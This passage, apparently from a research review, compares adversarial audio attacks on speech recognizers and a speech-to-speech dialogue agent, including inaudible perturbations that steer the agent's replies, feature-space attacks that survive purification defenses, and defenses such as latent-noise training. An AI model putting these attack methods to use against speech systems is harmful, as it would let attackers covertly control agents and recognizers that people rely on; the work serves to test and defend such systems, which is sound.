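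Roh and colleagues ran the first and third attacks against Opus, and their results match the last column. Prescott and colleagues ran the first two against neural codecs in front of speech recognizers, and the better gradient raised the errors sharply, consistent with the middle column. The two papers differ in codecs, models and goals, so each account could be right for its own case.

An attack on a model that takes in sound only through a codec also supports the gradient account. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked an agent built like Moshi. They changed the waveform and kept every frequency component of the change below the speech's masking threshold. To compute gradients, they differentiated the codec's encoder exactly and treated only the quantizer as the identity.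 The agent gave the attacker's chosen kind of response in 91.7% of trials.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that waveform perturbations fail because codecs discard them. The codec runs at about 1.1 kbps, far below the bitrates at which CodecAttack had difficulty with Opus, and the perturbation consists entirely of sound that should be inaudible to people. The success criterion was easier to meet, though, because a language model judged whether the response had the intended meaning, sorted into nine types, while Roh and colleagues required an exact sentence. An attack on a model's own tokenizer also has to survive only one fixed codec.

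An attack that needs no gradient through the defense supports the search-space account. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturbed the features that WavLM computes from speech and turned them back into sound with a vocoder. They searched against the small version of Whisper with no defense, then applied defenses to the finished audio. The table gives the word error rate on LibriSpeech. VMI-FGSM is a waveform attack that uses the gradients of nearby inputs to stabilize its own.

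| Attack | No defense | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.75% | 6.45% | 6.76% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 16.28% | 15.47% | 8.38% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 42.04% | 55.36% | 42.38% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 68.39% | 57.03% | 70.86% |

The feature attack remains nearly as effective when AudioPure is applied, although this diffusion defense held up well against PGD on spoken digits. Poor gradients through the defense can't explain the difference between the two attacks, because neither used those gradients. The choice between feature space and the waveform clearly matters when the attacker ignores the defense. It matters less against WaveGuard, where the best waveform attack nearly matches the feature attack.

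Two things weaken this evidence. Liao and colleagues cap the change in the features at a tenth of their size but don't cap the change in the waveform, so the comparison with PGD isn't at equal loudness. In their Mandarin results, AudioPure gives a character error rate of 27.67% on clean speech but 5.96% on speech under one of the attacks, which is implausible and may be a mistake in the table. None of the defenses in the comparison is a neural codec.

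The feature attack also transferred to other recognizers, with a word error rate of 52.96% on the large version of Whisper and 42.12% on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer. CodecAttack did not transfer between models, but it had to produce an exact sentence, which is much harder than garbling a transcript.

### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could separate the explanations by running all four attacks from the table of predictions on the same recordings, with the same model and codec. EnCodec in front of Qwen2-Audio would be a good choice because a softened quantizer gives EnCodec an accurate gradient, while Opus would first need a differentiable approximation.

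The attacks should share a limit on total noise power instead of a cap on each sample, so that the waveform search can reach any solution the latent search finds. The researcher should also report each attack's success without compression, to catch a baseline that fails for reasons other than compression. A fifth attack, which changes samples but multiplies its gradient by JJᵀ, would show whether the decoder helps by cleaning the gradient or by restricting the search space.

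If the waveform attack succeeds with the accurate gradient, compression had only appeared robust, as JPEG did for images. If only the latent attacks succeed, an operator should expect quiet changes to individual samples to fail but should still plan for attackers who work in a codec's latent space. If all four attacks fail at small budgets and succeed only when the perturbation is loud, that would be the best evidence so far that a codec removes quiet perturbations. Repeating the attacks over a range of budgets would then show how loud a perturbation must be to succeed.

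### Defenses proposed since

Roh and colleagues suggest three defenses against CodecAttack: training the model on latent perturbations, checking whether resynthesis through a different codec changes the answer, and randomizing the preprocessing. They did not test these defenses and note that an adaptive attacker could respond to each.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested something close to the first. While training their agent, they added random noise to the codec's latent vectors before quantization, matching the noise to the natural spread of those vectors around each codebook entry. They also added noise to the waveform, shaped to follow the masking threshold, and trained the agent to respond the same way with and without the noise. The finished agent runs as usual, with no extra computation. The table shows the percentage of attacks that got the intended response and the word error rate on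 clean speech.

| Defense | Attacker's response | Clean word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Speech enhancement in front of the agent | 53.7% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Latent and waveform noise in training | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Demucs, a speech enhancement network that resembles a codec front end, did worst among these defenses. The defenses that changed the model did better than Demucs, which changed the audio.

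The 8.3% success rate is as suspect as the earlier results for neural codecs. The attacks on the defended agent still use the identity gradient across the quantizer, and Shamsaie and Modarressi tried neither a softened quantizer nor a search in the codec's latent space. Success also stays below 9% as the budget rises from −20 to 0 dB relative to the masking threshold, a tenfold increase in amplitude. This flat curve could mean that the search is failing or that the agent is robust over this range, and larger budgets would help to tell which.

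They also built a version with a mathematical guarantee, which adds random noise to the latents 1,000 times per decision and takes a vote. It guarantees 47% of decisions against latent changes up to a size of 0.5. They estimate that the largest change it can cover corresponds to a waveform perturbation at about −26 dB, half the amplitude of the weakest attack they tried. That conversion relies on an estimate of how strongly the encoder amplifies changes, so the guarantee holds for the latents but only approximately for the audio.

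Other recent work still does not test compression against informed attackers. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which presents a denial-of-service attack on speech language models, reports that lossy compression weakens the attack but warns that an attacker could optimize for the compression. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* omits one rival defense from its adaptive test because each evaluation takes three diffusion passes. A slow defense can thus keep a good score because the computation required has discouraged thorough attacks on it.
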